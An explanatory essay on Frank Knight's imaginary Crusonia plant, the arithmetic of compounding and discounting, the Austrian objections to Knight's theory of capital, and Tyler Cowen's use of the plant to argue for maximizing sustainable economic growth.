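# Frank Knight's Crusonia plant and the argument for compounding growth

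## The plant Frank Knight imagined in 1944

The Crusonia plant is an imaginary plant that grows at a constant percentage rate forever, except for what its owners cut off and eat. It is close to the simplest economy in which people have to choose between consuming more now and more later. The American economist Frank Knight described it in 1944, in a paper about the yield of investment. In 2018 the American economist Tyler Cowen borrowed it for his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which argues that societies should maximize sustainable growth.

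Knight (1885–1972) helped establish the Chicago school of economics and, according to Econlib's *Knight's Life*, taught future Nobel laureates Milton Friedman, George Stigler and James Buchanan. He also distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds of a loss and insure against it, from uncertainty, where nobody can know the odds. Economics classes still teach this distinction, according to Econlib.

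### The question behind the plant

Through the 1930s Knight argued with much of his profession about capital, meaning anything people produce or keep because it yields output later, such as machines, buildings or herds. Mehta (2003), in *Frank Knight and the Productivity of Capital*, explains that Knight wanted a theory that could account for the actual growth of progressive societies. Knight thought economists would first have to drop what they still kept of David Ricardo's theory of production, and he would have to develop his own explanation of why capital is productive. Mehta concludes that Knight failed to explain this or, at best, left the explanation incomplete.

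The dispute was about the rate of return, which is the extra yearly output from an investment as a percentage of what went into it. A farmer who gives up 100 sacks of grain to drain a field, and then harvests 8 more sacks every year after covering the upkeep of the drains, earns 8%. Interest is the yearly price of a loan, also stated as a percentage. Knight thought the rate of return determines the interest rate. In *Capital, Time, and the Interest Rate*, Knight (1934) reasoned that if people can always invest at a certain rate, nobody will pay more than that for a loan or lend for less.

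Each further unit invested in one thing tends to add less output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Knight's illustration is a house. The builder can make it last longer, make it bigger, or improve the finish of the door knobs, and will carry each improvement to the point where another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. But the builder can then put up a second house, a factory, or a railroad. Diminishing returns on one kind of investment therefore leave open whether the yield on new investment must fall as a whole society accumulates capital.

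In 1934 Knight accepted that the rate of return would fall as capital grew, if nothing else changed. He guessed that doubling society's total wealth would halve the rate of return. If people saved at the highest rates seen in boom years, this would happen about once a generation. He added that the rate could never reach zero unless every product that capital helps to make became free. But he denied that other things could stay unchanged for so long. Growing capital raises incomes, which makes saving easier, and new uses for capital had historically opened up quickly enough to prevent any general fall.

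Ten years later he devoted a paper to the question, "Diminishing Returns from Investment", in the *Journal of Political Economy* (volume 52, number 1, pages 26 to 47). In it he started with a simplified economy and added complications a few at a time. Gunning (2004), in *Knight's Theories of Socialism and Capital*, shows from the text that Knight began with a completely stationary economy, an imagined one in which capital, knowledge and wants stay the same year after year because people replace whatever wears out and add nothing to it. Knight then introduced new investment and held everything else constant. In a real economy, tastes, population and techniques all change while people are investing, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in the return comes from the investment itself.

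### One plant, one decision

Knight introduced the plant on page 30. It "grows indefinitely at a constant (geometric) rate", he wrote, "except as new tissue is cut away for consumption". The quotation here comes from Gunning, who took it from Boettke and Vaughn's *Knight and the Austrians on Capital, and the Problem of Socialism* (2002), which quotes Knight.

Geometric growth is growth by a fixed percentage. At 10%, a plant of 100 tonnes adds 10 tonnes in a year, and a plant of 200 tonnes adds 20. A real crop would run short of soil or light, but Knight's plant keeps the same percentage growth rate however big it gets, so he had assumed away diminishing returns. Under his 1934 guess, doubling the plant from 100 tonnes to 200 would have cut the return on a further tonne from 10% to 5%.

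As Boettke and Vaughn describe it, the only economic decision the people of Crusonia have to make is how much of the plant to cut. Elsewhere, saving and investing are separate acts, often done by different people. A household puts money in a bank, for example, and a firm borrows it to build a workshop. In Crusonia, people do both by leaving some of the new growth on the plant. Nobody has to decide what kind of capital to build. Austrian economists, who explain capital through time and individual plans, criticized Knight for leaving out that decision.

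The plant belongs with another simplification in the same paper, the "Crusoe economy" of one person alone on an island. Knight held that the theory behind a decision to invest is essentially the same for a Crusoe as for a whole society, and a Crusoe's affairs are much easier to follow. He has nobody to borrow from, so economists can't mix up interest on loans with the return on investment, which Knight blamed for "terrible confusion". He also has no money. Knight (1935) wrote in *Professor Hayek and the Theory of Investment* that people who try to liquidate their investments in a depression mostly want cash rather than goods to consume, and their scramble for cash raises monetary problems that have little to do with what capital produces.

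Crusoe also cannot sell his capital, so he can consume it only by physically using it up. In a market economy, an owner who wants to consume his capital can sell it, and the house or machine stays in use under the new owner. Knight pointed out that such a sale redistributes ownership, and society loses only the small addition to its capital that the seller would otherwise have made.

In Crusonia, the plant is both capital and food, so both can be measured by weight. In an ordinary economy, a ship, a loom and an orchard have no common unit except their value. Knight measured the capital in any such item as the value of the net income it could yield for ever, which nobody can calculate without already having a rate of return. The plant's rate of return can be calculated without prices, as tonnes of growth per tonne of plant.

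### The origin of the name

The plant does not appear in Knight's articles of 1934 and 1935, though both contain ideas that it makes literal. In 1934 Knight argued that capital is normally perpetual, because owners set aside part of the yield from their machines to replace them as they wear out, and so preserve the earning power. The Crusonia plant lives on without being replaced. In 1935 he used crops to explain an older theory that he rejected, in which one year's harvest feeds the labourers who grow the next. The plant of 1944 has no such yearly cycle of labour and harvest, and its growth does not depend on any work by the people who eat from it.

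The plant is most likely named after the place where it grows, Crusonia, which would be Crusoe's land with a Latin ending. Knight discusses the Crusoe economy on page 29 of the 1944 paper. On page 43, in a passage that Gunning quotes, he compares a state of the investment market with the one "in Crusonia", as one might speak of a country. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, instead traces the name to trees in Daniel Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* that reinforce their own growth in a similar way, but it gives no source.

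### The arithmetic of cutting

Write *K* for the size of the plant at the start of a year, *r* for its growth rate, and *C* for what the people cut at the end of the year. Over the year the plant changes by

*rK* − *C*.

If the people cut exactly *rK*, the plant ends the year at the size it began, and they can eat the same amount every year forever. This is a stationary economy with a single item of capital. If they cut less, the plant grows. Knight's definition mentions only new tissue, so strictly *C* never exceeds *rK*, but the equation also covers larger cuts. Suppose the plant weighs 100 tonnes and grows 10% a year, and its owners eat 15 tonnes a year. They can take eleven full harvests, but at the twelfth only about 8 tonnes remain, and eating those uses up the plant.

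In 1935, Knight had made the same point about accounting. People have produced what they consume in a year only if they have also kept up the equipment they used. Otherwise, part of their consumption comes out of resources that existed when the year began, and Knight called this disinvestment.

A tonne left on the plant instead of being eaten today grows to 1 + *r* tonnes in a year, so the rate of return in Crusonia is *r*. The owners' patience affects how much they cut, and so how big the plant becomes, but not how fast an uncut tonne grows.

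The taste that matters most here is time preference, which means valuing a good more when it comes sooner. Knight thought it made no sense to treat this as a general trait of human nature. He suggested that a person made to eat today's and tomorrow's rations together would normally be worse off whether he ate them today or tomorrow, and that nobody could say in advance which would be worse. He granted that life is short and uncertain, but in his account an individual decides only how much of current income to invest. The technical opportunities, of which Crusonia has only one, have already set the rate of return.

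The plant also fits Knight's 1934 definition of interest as the percentage by which people can raise a permanent income by going without one year of that income. The owners of the 100-tonne plant can eat 10 tonnes a year indefinitely. If they eat none of it for a year, the plant grows to 110 tonnes, and from then on they can eat 11 tonnes a year without shrinking it. They have given up 10 tonnes once and gained 1 tonne a year forever, a return of 10%.

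### Two plans for the same plant

Few people would fast for a year, but the owners of the 100-tonne plant could eat only part of its growth. Under plan A, they eat all the growth, 10 tonnes, every year, so the plant stays at 100 tonnes. Under plan B, they eat half of the growth each year, starting with 5 tonnes in the first year, and leave the rest on the plant. The plant and the harvest then both increase by 5% a year. All figures in the table are in tonnes.

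| Year | Harvest, plan A | Harvest, plan B | Total eaten, plan A | Total eaten, plan B | Plant left, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5 | 105 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 | 100 | 63 | 163 |
| 15 | 10 | 9.9 | 150 | 108 | 208 |
| 16 | 10 | 10.4 | 160 | 118 | 218 |
| 27 | 10 | 17.8 | 270 | 273 | 373 |
| 50 | 10 | 54.6 | 500 | 1,047 | 1,147 |

Anything that grows 5% a year doubles in a little over 14 years, so the harvest under plan B is just short of 10 tonnes in year 15 and exceeds 10 tonnes in year 16. By then, the people on plan B have eaten about 42 tonnes less than they would have under plan A, and they don't make up the difference until year 27. After 50 years, they have eaten more than twice as much as they would have under plan A and own a plant eleven times the size.

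Some of those who consumed less in year 1 will be dead by year 27. Knight saw the same difficulty with saving in general. He thought it hardly possible that the average saver, at ordinary rates of interest, lives long enough to get back the income given up. He wrote that an investment eventually returns more than it cost, but that this takes twenty years or so, and on average considerably longer. The person who enjoys the excess is therefore generally not the one who waited for it.

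The choice between the plans depends on how much later harvests count. Economists express this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits relative to present ones. At a discount rate of 10%, 11 tonnes due in a year are worth 10 tonnes today. If the first harvest comes a year from now and the discount rate, written as a decimal, is *d*, plan A's harvests are worth 10/*d* tonnes today. Plan B's are worth 5/(*d* − 0.05) tonnes if *d* is above 0.05.

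At a discount rate of 10%, both plans are worth exactly 100 tonnes, the weight of the plant. They tie because the plant also grows by 10% a year. A tonne left uncut becomes 1.1 tonnes in a year, which discounting turns back into 1, so postponing a meal neither gains nor loses anything. At any lower rate, plan B is worth more. At 8%, plan A is worth 125 tonnes and plan B about 167, and at 6% they are worth about 167 and 500. At 12%, plan A is worth more, by 83 tonnes to 71. At 5% or below, the sum for plan B has no limit, because the harvests grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks them.

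Delaying the harvest is worthwhile only if someone eventually eats the plant. If its owners never cut it, the plant would weigh about 1.4 million tonnes after a century, but there would be no harvest to value at any discount rate. Knight wrote that "consuming in the infinite future is mathematically identical with not consuming at all".

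## What Knight used the plant to argue, and the Austrian objections

The Crusonia plant grows 10% a year at any size because Knight defined it that way. He still had to show that an economy of machines and buildings could resemble it. In the 1930s he argued that capital taken as a whole is permanent, and in 1944 he added that investment produces knowledge, which can stop the rate of return from falling. Austrian economists criticized the idea of permanent capital before Knight devised the plant, and later Austrians criticized the plant too.

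### Capital as a permanent fund

Knight's opponents followed the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that using more capital means using longer, more roundabout methods of production. For example, a man can catch fish by hand today, or he can spend a week making a net and catch more fish afterwards. Making the net lengthens the time between his first work and his meal.

Knight replied that nobody can say how long production takes. In 1934 he asked when the production of a glass of milk begins, and thought the question had no sensible answer. Somebody fed the cow, but somebody else had already built the barn, with tools that others had made. Nor can anyone say when people will finish consuming the results of feeding the cow. Knight saw making equipment more durable as only one of infinitely many ways to invest more.

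Knight preferred to look at capital as a whole. In a growing society, he wrote, economists can take the replacement of a worn-out machine for granted as "a technological detail", and it makes no difference to the theory whether the new machine resembles the old one. On this view, capital is a fund of earning power that outlasts every item in it. In 1935 Knight compared a single investment to one part of a machine. The owner cannot get back the money spent on the part without breaking up the machine, and the machine belongs to a system of production that extends far beyond the firm.

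A fund that lasts forever can still earn less on each successive addition, so Knight needed a further argument to deal with diminishing returns.

### Knowledge and the rate of return

Suppose output rises with the cube root of capital, so that eight times the capital produces only twice the output. The return on a further unit is then proportional to

1 / *K*^(2/3),

where *K* is the amount of capital. Since 8^(2/3) is 4, eight times the capital cuts the return to a quarter, from 10% to 2.5%. The table compares this rule with Knight's guess of 1934, that doubling society's wealth would halve the return if nothing else changed.

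| Capital, as a multiple of the starting amount | Return under the cube-root rule | Return under Knight's 1934 guess | Return in Crusonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 10% |

Knight's guess is more pessimistic than the cube-root rule, and he called it "probably a conservative one for our argument". At the highest saving rates he considered, capital would grow eightfold in about three generations.

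If a fixed share of capital wears out each year, eight times as much capital needs eight times as much replacement, but under the cube-root rule it produces only twice as much output. People who save a fixed share of their output will eventually use all their savings to replace worn-out capital, and the economy will stop growing.

In 1934 Knight had relied on history, which showed that new uses for capital kept turning up. In 1944 he gave a reason to expect them, arguing that nearly all investment is partly an experiment. Gunning quotes his central claim, from page 40, that "all investment consists, in part, of investment in new knowledge". Engineers who build a bridge from an unfamiliar material learn how it behaves, and the next engineers can use what they learned. Knight thought even routine work involves some exploration. On page 41 he called the relation between investment in knowledge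 and all other investment the main issue in the problem of diminishing returns.

Knowledge also tends to last. Knight wrote on page 46 that when a better machine makes an old one obsolete, it is reasonable to assume the new machine carries the old knowledge forward. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so "knowledge is in general cumulative".

In the cube-root economy, if capital grows eightfold, people must also learn to get four times as much output from any given amount of capital for the return on a further unit to be 10% again. Output then grows eightfold too. If they learn to get only twice as much, the return is 5%. Knight had found a reason why returns need not fall, but it does not guarantee that people will learn fast enough to hold them steady.

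Knight did not claim to know how fast they would learn. He thought the creation of knowledge was very hard to treat as a quantity, and wrote that one can hardly think of an investor "knowing" the return in advance, or even whether there will be one. He added on page 47 that action always involves "some element of faith", and that whether the faith is reasonable is a matter of judgment, which science and logic cannot settle.

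### The AK model

Growth economists later built models with the same arithmetic as Crusonia. The simplest is the AK model, in which output is

*Y* = *AK*.

Here *A* is a constant and *K* is capital, including skills and knowledge as well as machines. If people save a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate *sA* − *δ*. In plan B for the 100-tonne plant, *A* is 10%, half of output is saved and nothing wears out, so the economy grows 5% a year forever.

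Gunning calls Knight's theory the predecessor of the many models that explain growth from within the economy. Cohen (2006), in *The Kaldor/Knight controversy*, similarly calls Knight's view that growing knowledge offsets diminishing returns an "unacknowledged 'precursor' of new growth theory".

Knight would probably have objected to the *K* in the AK model, which adds machines and skills together and gives the total a fixed yield. In 1935 he thought it correct not to call human skills capital in a free society, because nobody can buy or sell a free person and so that person's abilities have no definite market value. Knight's plant also has a fixed yield, but his conclusions about real economies were much less definite.

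### Hayek on the fund that maintains itself

Friedrich Hayek's reply to Knight, *The Mythology of Capital*, appeared in February 1936, eight years before Knight introduced the plant. Hayek was criticizing the idea of capital as a permanent fund in Knight's earlier articles, so his reply applies to the plant only as far as the plant depends on that idea.

Hayek conceded at the outset that Böhm-Bawerk's single average period of production for a whole economy was a meaningless abstraction. But he kept the claim that whenever people use more capital, some resources yield their return later than they would have otherwise.

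Knight's counterexample was a farmer who switches to a faster crop and takes two harvests a year instead of one. The farmer may need more capital, although the growing time is shorter. Hayek answered that Knight had not explained what the extra capital was for. If it pays former field hands to make tools, more time passes between their work and the crop than when they worked in the field. If it draws workers from another trade, society needs new savings only if their old work yielded its product sooner. Hayek was therefore measuring the time between each worker's labour and its product, not the length of the crop cycle. This answers Knight's example, but it makes Hayek's claim much harder to check, because nobody could trace every hour of labour to the meal it eventually helps to produce. Knight also conceded in October 1935 that some of his statements had been "too sweeping" for small investments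 that people use up and reproduce in a regular cycle.

Hayek's main objection was that capital goods wear out, and somebody has to decide whether to replace them and with what. An investment at first yields income only for a limited time, and the income becomes permanent only if the owners keep choosing to reinvest. Hayek thought that Knight had assumed the income was permanent and left out the decisions that economists needed to explain.

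The difficulty is greatest when owners replace a worn-out good with a different one. Suppose a canal company sets aside enough money to replace its barges, and then a railway takes most of its traffic. The company can buy identical barges and still lose most of its earning power. If it buys lorries instead, it is unclear what would count as having the same amount of capital. Knight had conceded in a 1935 footnote that economists cannot define exactly what it means to keep capital intact, though he thought the notion clear and the measurement fairly accurate. Hayek replied that in a changing world nobody keeps capital constant in any quantitative sense, so conclusions that assume constant capital do not apply to anything real.

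Knight's articles sometimes assumed that investors foresee the future correctly. Hayek pointed out that with perfect foresight people would settle every use of capital in their original plan and never have to revise it. The concept of a capital fund would then have a clear meaning only where nobody needed it. Knight had acknowledged in 1934 that owners can move capital freely to meet changes they foresaw, but only to a limited extent to meet unforeseen ones. He treated this as a separate problem from the theory of capital, but Hayek thought a theory of capital had to solve it.

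Knight and Hayek also disagreed about how far returns could fall. Knight had said that the rate of return could reach zero only if every product that capital helps to make became free. Hayek thought this as implausible as saying that air could be free only if everything that takes air to produce were free too. A machine that takes 100 days of labour to build and saves exactly 100 days over its life has a return of zero, but neither the machine nor its products are free. Hayek seems to have been right, though he accepted Knight's reasoning for goods that last forever.

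He did not expect the rate to reach zero in practice, because unforeseen changes always create new chances for profitable investment. But he had excluded new technical knowledge from his analysis of what additional capital does, so his article does not answer Knight's 1944 argument that investment itself adds to knowledge.

### Capital goods and conflicting plans

In 1941, Knight returned to the subject in a long review of a treatise by Ludwig von Mises, another leading Austrian. Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, writes in his chapter of *The Economics of Ludwig von Mises* (1976) that Knight concentrated on capital and interest because there his disagreement with Mises "reaches down to basic premises and methods".

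Kirzner's own objection starts from the differences between capital goods. Each good is worth something only as part of somebody's plan, and those plans may conflict. One investor builds a sawmill, counting on timber from a nearby forest, and another buys the forest to keep it as a hunting estate. Each values his property assuming his plan will succeed. Adding the two values gives a total that the economy can't deliver, because at least one of the plans will fail. This can't happen in Crusonia, because every tonne of the plant is the same and has only one use besides growing.

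According to Cohen, Knight himself denied, in his 1930s controversy with the economist Nicholas Kaldor, that capital is a distinct factor of production or that economists can measure it in a theoretically consistent way. Kaldor, who was moving away from Austrian theory, accepted both claims. Cohen adds that this exchange helped shift later disputes about capital from roundabout production to diminishing returns, the subject of Knight's 1944 paper.

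Differences between capital goods can also support Knight's case. In a February 2020 comment on Econlib, the economist Deirdre McCloskey contrasted a second, identical gas station, which will meet diminishing returns, with a restaurant next door, which embodies a different idea and complements the gas station. If capital goods differ because the ideas behind them differ, people in an economy with more kinds of capital may have learned more.

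Boettke and Vaughn criticized the plant itself, which they took to be a metaphor for a country's capital stock and Knight's most mature statement on capital and interest. In Knight's model, they wrote, nobody deliberately chooses which capital goods to buy or which ventures to risk money on. They concluded that his final model does not even touch on the problems people face in making real investment decisions.

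### Gunning's defence

Gunning replied in 2004 that Boettke and Vaughn had mistaken a teaching device for a theory. He compared the plant to the "natural rate of unemployment", a benchmark economists use knowing that actual unemployment will differ from it. In his reading, the plant represents an economy in which investment adds to human knowledge at a constant rate. Knight did not believe that real knowledge grows so steadily, and used the plant to isolate the question of what makes knowledge grow.

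The passages Gunning quotes support him on Knight's method. The plant belongs to the early, simplified stage of the paper, and by page 46 Knight was writing about investors who can't know their returns. So Boettke and Vaughn's complaint is a fair criticism of the plant but not of the whole paper. But saying that investors act partly on faith doesn't explain how they choose between projects, or what happens when their plans conflict.

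Gunning has less support for his claim that the plant stands for knowledge. Knight introduced the plant on page 30, ten pages before the passage on investment in knowledge. In Gunning's main quotation about Crusonia, from page 43, Knight is discussing people's beliefs about the future, which he says could, for a limited period, produce almost any situation in the investment market, including one like Crusonia's. The comparison is also awkward because the people of Crusonia use up the part of the plant they eat, whereas people can use an idea without using it up.

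Gunning also takes Knight's argument to imply that technical knowledge needs no maintenance. Knight's sentence about new machines carrying old knowledge forward suggests this, but in 1934 he had remarked that intangible capital may "require expensive upkeep". Even if a machine preserves its design, somebody still has to train people to build and repair it.

Gunning was more sympathetic to critics of Knight's earlier articles. He wrote that before 1944 Knight had not clearly identified a cause of growth, so readers had some justification for finding his theory mystical. Even in his 1941 review of Mises, Knight mentioned invention only on the last page.

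Mehta judged that Knight, in those earlier debates, never adequately explained why capital is productive. Knight's 1944 argument still does not fully answer this criticism, because learning may explain why a 10% return does not fall as capital accumulates, but not why the return was 10% to begin with.

### Upkeep and fit in a growing economy

Another commenter on Econlib accepted that a refinery and a grocery store differ, but asked what "avoidable error" a simple model that ignores the difference would cause in conclusions about the economy as a whole. Austrians can point to depressions, some of which Hayek explained by the difficulty of adapting existing capital to changes that investors had not foreseen. A model in which capital maintains itself and moves easily between uses leaves out this difficulty.

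Whether Knight can leave out the details of capital when describing growth over several generations depends on whether the losses from clashing plans and bad replacements change as the economy grows. Suppose capital would grow 10% a year if every investment fitted with the others, but these losses destroy 2% of it each year. If the loss stays at 2%, Knight can leave the details out and give his plant a growth rate of 8%. If a larger economy has more kinds of capital to fit together, and the loss rises to 4% and then 6%, growth slows to 6% and then 4%, and an economist who assumed a constant rate would miss the slowdown.

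Knight could reply that people also learn how to choose and combine capital goods, and that this learning is part of the knowledge that investment produces. An Austrian could accept this and still insist that the learning happens through the separate, often mistaken plans of individual investors, which the plant leaves out. They would still disagree about whether people learn to combine capital goods as fast as combining them gets harder, and neither Knight's argument nor Hayek's settles that.

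## Tyler Cowen's case for maximizing sustainable growth

Tyler Cowen uses Knight's plant to ask what a society should value, whereas Knight used it to ask what investment yields. When a choice is hard, Cowen advises looking for the option that resembles a Crusonia plant, meaning one that sustains itself and creates more value over time. In the extracts from his book in sive.rs' *Stubborn Attachments*, he prefers such a plant to a lovelier one that dies after a month and leaves no successors.

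Cowen also changed the plant, describing it to Wiblin (2018), in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, as something like an apple tree, whose seeds fall and grow into more trees that bear more apples. In Knight's version, people eat the plant itself, so every meal leaves it smaller than it would have been. People can eat apples and still have plenty of seeds, so Cowen's version almost removes the conflict between eating and growing, although in a real economy somebody still has to save.

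Cowen told Wiblin that the plant's real counterpart is a modern, well-functioning economy. People have new ideas, most ideas don't disappear, and people in countries with good institutions build on them. This is close to Knight's 1944 argument that investment adds to knowledge and knowledge accumulates. Cowen thinks real growth comes in spurts, after breakthroughs such as machines that run on fossil fuels, rather than evenly like the plant's.

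### The easy comparison

Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others. If a country stops taxing imported cloth, shoppers pay less and some weavers lose their jobs. Economists have no agreed way to weigh the shoppers' gain against the weavers' loss. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual preferences into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few seemingly reasonable conditions.

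Cowen largely avoids this problem by comparing societies with very different levels of wealth. In an essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debate, he argues that life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone. Denmark, for example, is a better place to live than Burkina Faso, and better than it was in 1930. He told Wiblin that people's choices about where to migrate support this judgment, and that the judgment is obvious when one society's standard of living is three to five times another's.

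Some critics doubt that wealth does so much good. A reviewer at the blog Saverocity points to surveys in which people above a certain level of wealth report little extra happiness. Cowen replies that people's expectations affect how they describe their lives. Kenyans report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do, but he doesn't conclude that Kenyans are healthier. The example shows that surveys can mislead, though not by how much. He also thinks that wealth supports creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces, and he concedes that someone who values only happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable.

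The argument so far doesn't settle what a government should do about the tax on cloth, so Cowen works backwards from the outcome. If a much richer society is better, people should favour the choices that lead to one, which are the ones that raise sustainable growth.

### The compounding figures

Small differences in growth can produce very large gaps in income. Cowen writes that if a country raises its growth rate by two percentage points, its income after 55.5 years will be three times what it would otherwise have been. This is right if the alternative is no growth, because 1.02^55.5 is 3.00. If growth rises from 2% to 4%, tripling takes about 57 years, because the ratio between the two incomes grows by slightly less than 2% a year (1.04 / 1.02 = 1.0196).

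Cowen also writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Since 1.01^120 is 3.3, they would have had about 30% of their actual income. The comparison holds if Mexicans in 1990 had about 30% of the American standard of living, but Cowen gives no figure for Mexico in his essay.

The table compares two economies that start out equal. It shows how many times richer the faster-growing one becomes if its lead widens by a fixed percentage every year.

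| Lead widens each year by | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until three times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1,099 |
| 0.5% | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 220 |
| 1% | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.70 | 110 |
| 2% | 1.64 | 2.69 | 7.24 | 55.5 |

If a reform permanently adds half a percentage point to annual growth, income will take about 220 years to reach triple what it would have been without the reform. Nobody who votes for the reform will live to see that result, so Cowen also has to argue that people two centuries from now matter.

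### Why Cowen does not discount well-being

Cowen told Wiblin that if society discounts the future at 5% or 7%, a nickel today can be worth more than saving the world hundreds of years from now. At 7%, five cents today is worth as much as $21,000 trillion in 600 years, which is about 200 times what the world now produces in a year. At 5%, it takes more than 800 years to reach that sum. Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, did the same calculation with lives and found that at 5%, one life today is worth 39 billion lives in 500 years.

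The nickel example is a good argument against applying high discount rates for centuries, but it doesn't show that the right rate is zero. At 0.1% a year, a life in 500 years still counts for about 60% of a life today. Cowen says his argument doesn't need a rate of exactly zero in all circumstances, as long as the chance of a much better future has decisive weight in present choices.

His second example is meant to show that dates don't matter in themselves. Astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light age much more slowly than people on Earth, so they might come back in 200 years having aged only one year. At a discount rate of 5%, their well-being after they return would count for about one seventeen-thousandth as much as their well-being now. Cowen thinks it absurd to take less care of astronauts because they are travelling faster.

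A defender of discounting could measure the delay by each person's own clock, so that the discount for the astronauts covers only one year. But a child born 500 years from now will not have waited at all by her own clock, so this defence gives no reason to discount future generations. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, thought the astronaut example read like a half-joke. She took the real argument to be an analogy with space: if people matter just as much when they live far away, they should matter just as much when they live far in the future.

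People prefer to have good things sooner, but Cowen thinks this impatience is mostly about the present moment. Someone may choose a dollar today over three dollars in three weeks, yet value a benefit in ten years barely more than the same benefit in twenty. This pattern gives little support to discounting the future at a constant yearly rate. Markets also don't reflect the preferences of people who are not yet born.

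Cowen still accepts that firms should discount money, and the Crusonia plant shows how they can do so without caring less about the future. Even owners who care equally about a meal this year and a meal next year will prefer a tonne of plant now to a tonne next year, because today's tonne will have grown by then. Similarly, a firm discounts cash that it expects in 20 years because it could invest cash it had today.

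### The rule and its limits

Cowen concludes that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth. He means growth that can continue because it does not undermine the environment or the stability of civilization. He wants growth in a measure he calls Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, environmental amenities and what people produce at home to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. If everyone took a second job, GDP would rise, but Wealth Plus might fall because people would lose so much free time.

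Cowen holds that human rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. He treats these rights as absolute or nearly so, and says that killing innocent babies would be wrong even if it boosted growth. He doesn't set out how far rights extend, and admitted to Wiblin that he avoids the question. He did argue that a government that detains a million people in the hope of faster growth commits a definite wrong for a payoff as uncertain as a lottery ticket's. Wiblin objected that the distant effects of respecting rights are just as uncertain. Cowen then fell back on the view that some acts are simply wrong, so his case for rights does not come from his case for growth.

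Uncertainty also threatens the case for growth. If a driver stops at a traffic light, she slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and therefore which children they conceive. One of those children could become a dictator. Cowen answers that we should pursue benefits large enough to stand out above this "froth" of unpredictable effects. He thinks the best way to help the distant future is usually to invest in good institutions, norms and rules, because they are likely to be useful in many different futures. For example, people will need honest courts whatever they buy and sell.

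Cowen is much less confident about particular policies. Economists have a good idea of what damages growth, he writes, but know far less about what boosts it. He imagines a policy with a 2% chance of being the right one, when each alternative has a 1% chance. Its supporters have made the best choice available but are still almost certainly wrong. He therefore wants people to stay firmly committed to growth while being modest about how to achieve it.

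Callard thought this combination left little reason to change anything, because if nobody knows how to help the distant future, the safest course is to keep things roughly as they are. Cowen replied that nothing suggests present policies already maximize growth, and that he wants governments to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young. Callard pointed out that Cowen had defended this change with a claim about the value of lives, without showing that it would increase growth. Spending on the elderly may itself help growth, since people who expect care in old age may take more risks while they are young. Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur in the same debate, answered Callard more directly by listing reforms he expected to raise growth, including denser building in productive cities, more immigration and more basic research. But to defend any of them, Cowen would have to make the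 kind of policy claim that he tells people to hold modestly.

### What follows for redistribution

Cowen would redistribute wealth only up to the point that maximizes sustainable growth. He supports programmes against child malnutrition, which he thinks help poor societies grow faster. In *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity*, an interview with Gillespie, he called some redistribution "a really good investment". He opposes transfers that slow growth. A family that loses 60 cents in benefits for every extra dollar it earns has less reason to earn more, and the taxes that pay for the benefits may discourage businesses.

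The same reasoning can favour the rich. The Saverocity reviewer quotes Cowen as saying that utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, may support transfers from the poor to the rich. Cowen's reason is that a talented entrepreneur can probably earn a higher return than a disabled great-grandmother.

Cowen asks less of individuals than the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give up much of what they have to help the very poor. Cowen thinks most people do more for the future by working hard, saving and bringing up their children well. He still thinks they should give more to charity than they do, and recommends at least a tenth of their income.

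Cowen's rule for governments is harder to defend when the differences in growth are small. Suppose a programme for poor families lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points. After a century, income is nearly 10% lower than it would have been without the programme. That loss is far smaller than the gap between Denmark and Burkina Faso, and a government would again have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Income without the programme would be three times as high only after about 1,100 years. Cowen's easy comparison therefore supports large increases in growth much better than it supports maximizing growth at every opportunity.

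In the Cato Unbound debate, the sociologist Joshua Kim asked Cowen to work out the long-run cost of public spending on community colleges and of a higher minimum wage. Cowen replied that wise spending on education should also raise growth, and that something similar should be true of most other economic policies. He gave no estimates.

### The dispute over Wealth Plus

Lemieux complains that Cowen leaves "sustainability" largely undefined. Cowen also doesn't say how much each part of Wealth Plus is worth. The Saverocity reviewer, who values biodiversity highly, points out that Wealth Plus might stagnate or fall by his reckoning even as it compounds for centuries by Cowen's.

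For example, suppose that market output grows 3% a year, the natural environment shrinks 2% a year, and the growth of Wealth Plus is a weighted average of the two. Someone who gives nature a weight of 10% will find that Wealth Plus grows 2.5% a year, or almost twelvefold in a century. Someone who gives it a weight of 60% will find no growth, even though the two agree on every fact about the economy. They will keep disagreeing if forest becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, as fixed weights imply. If each hectare of forest instead kept the same value, growing output would eventually outweigh the loss of all the remaining forest, and both people would see growth.

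Lemieux also objects to the name, because wealth is a stock, which people own at a given moment, while Cowen is measuring a flow, which people produce over a year. In Crusonia, the plant is the stock and the harvest is the flow. Owners who cut more than the plant grows can take full harvests for years before it runs out, so judging whether growth can continue requires measuring the plant as well as the harvest.

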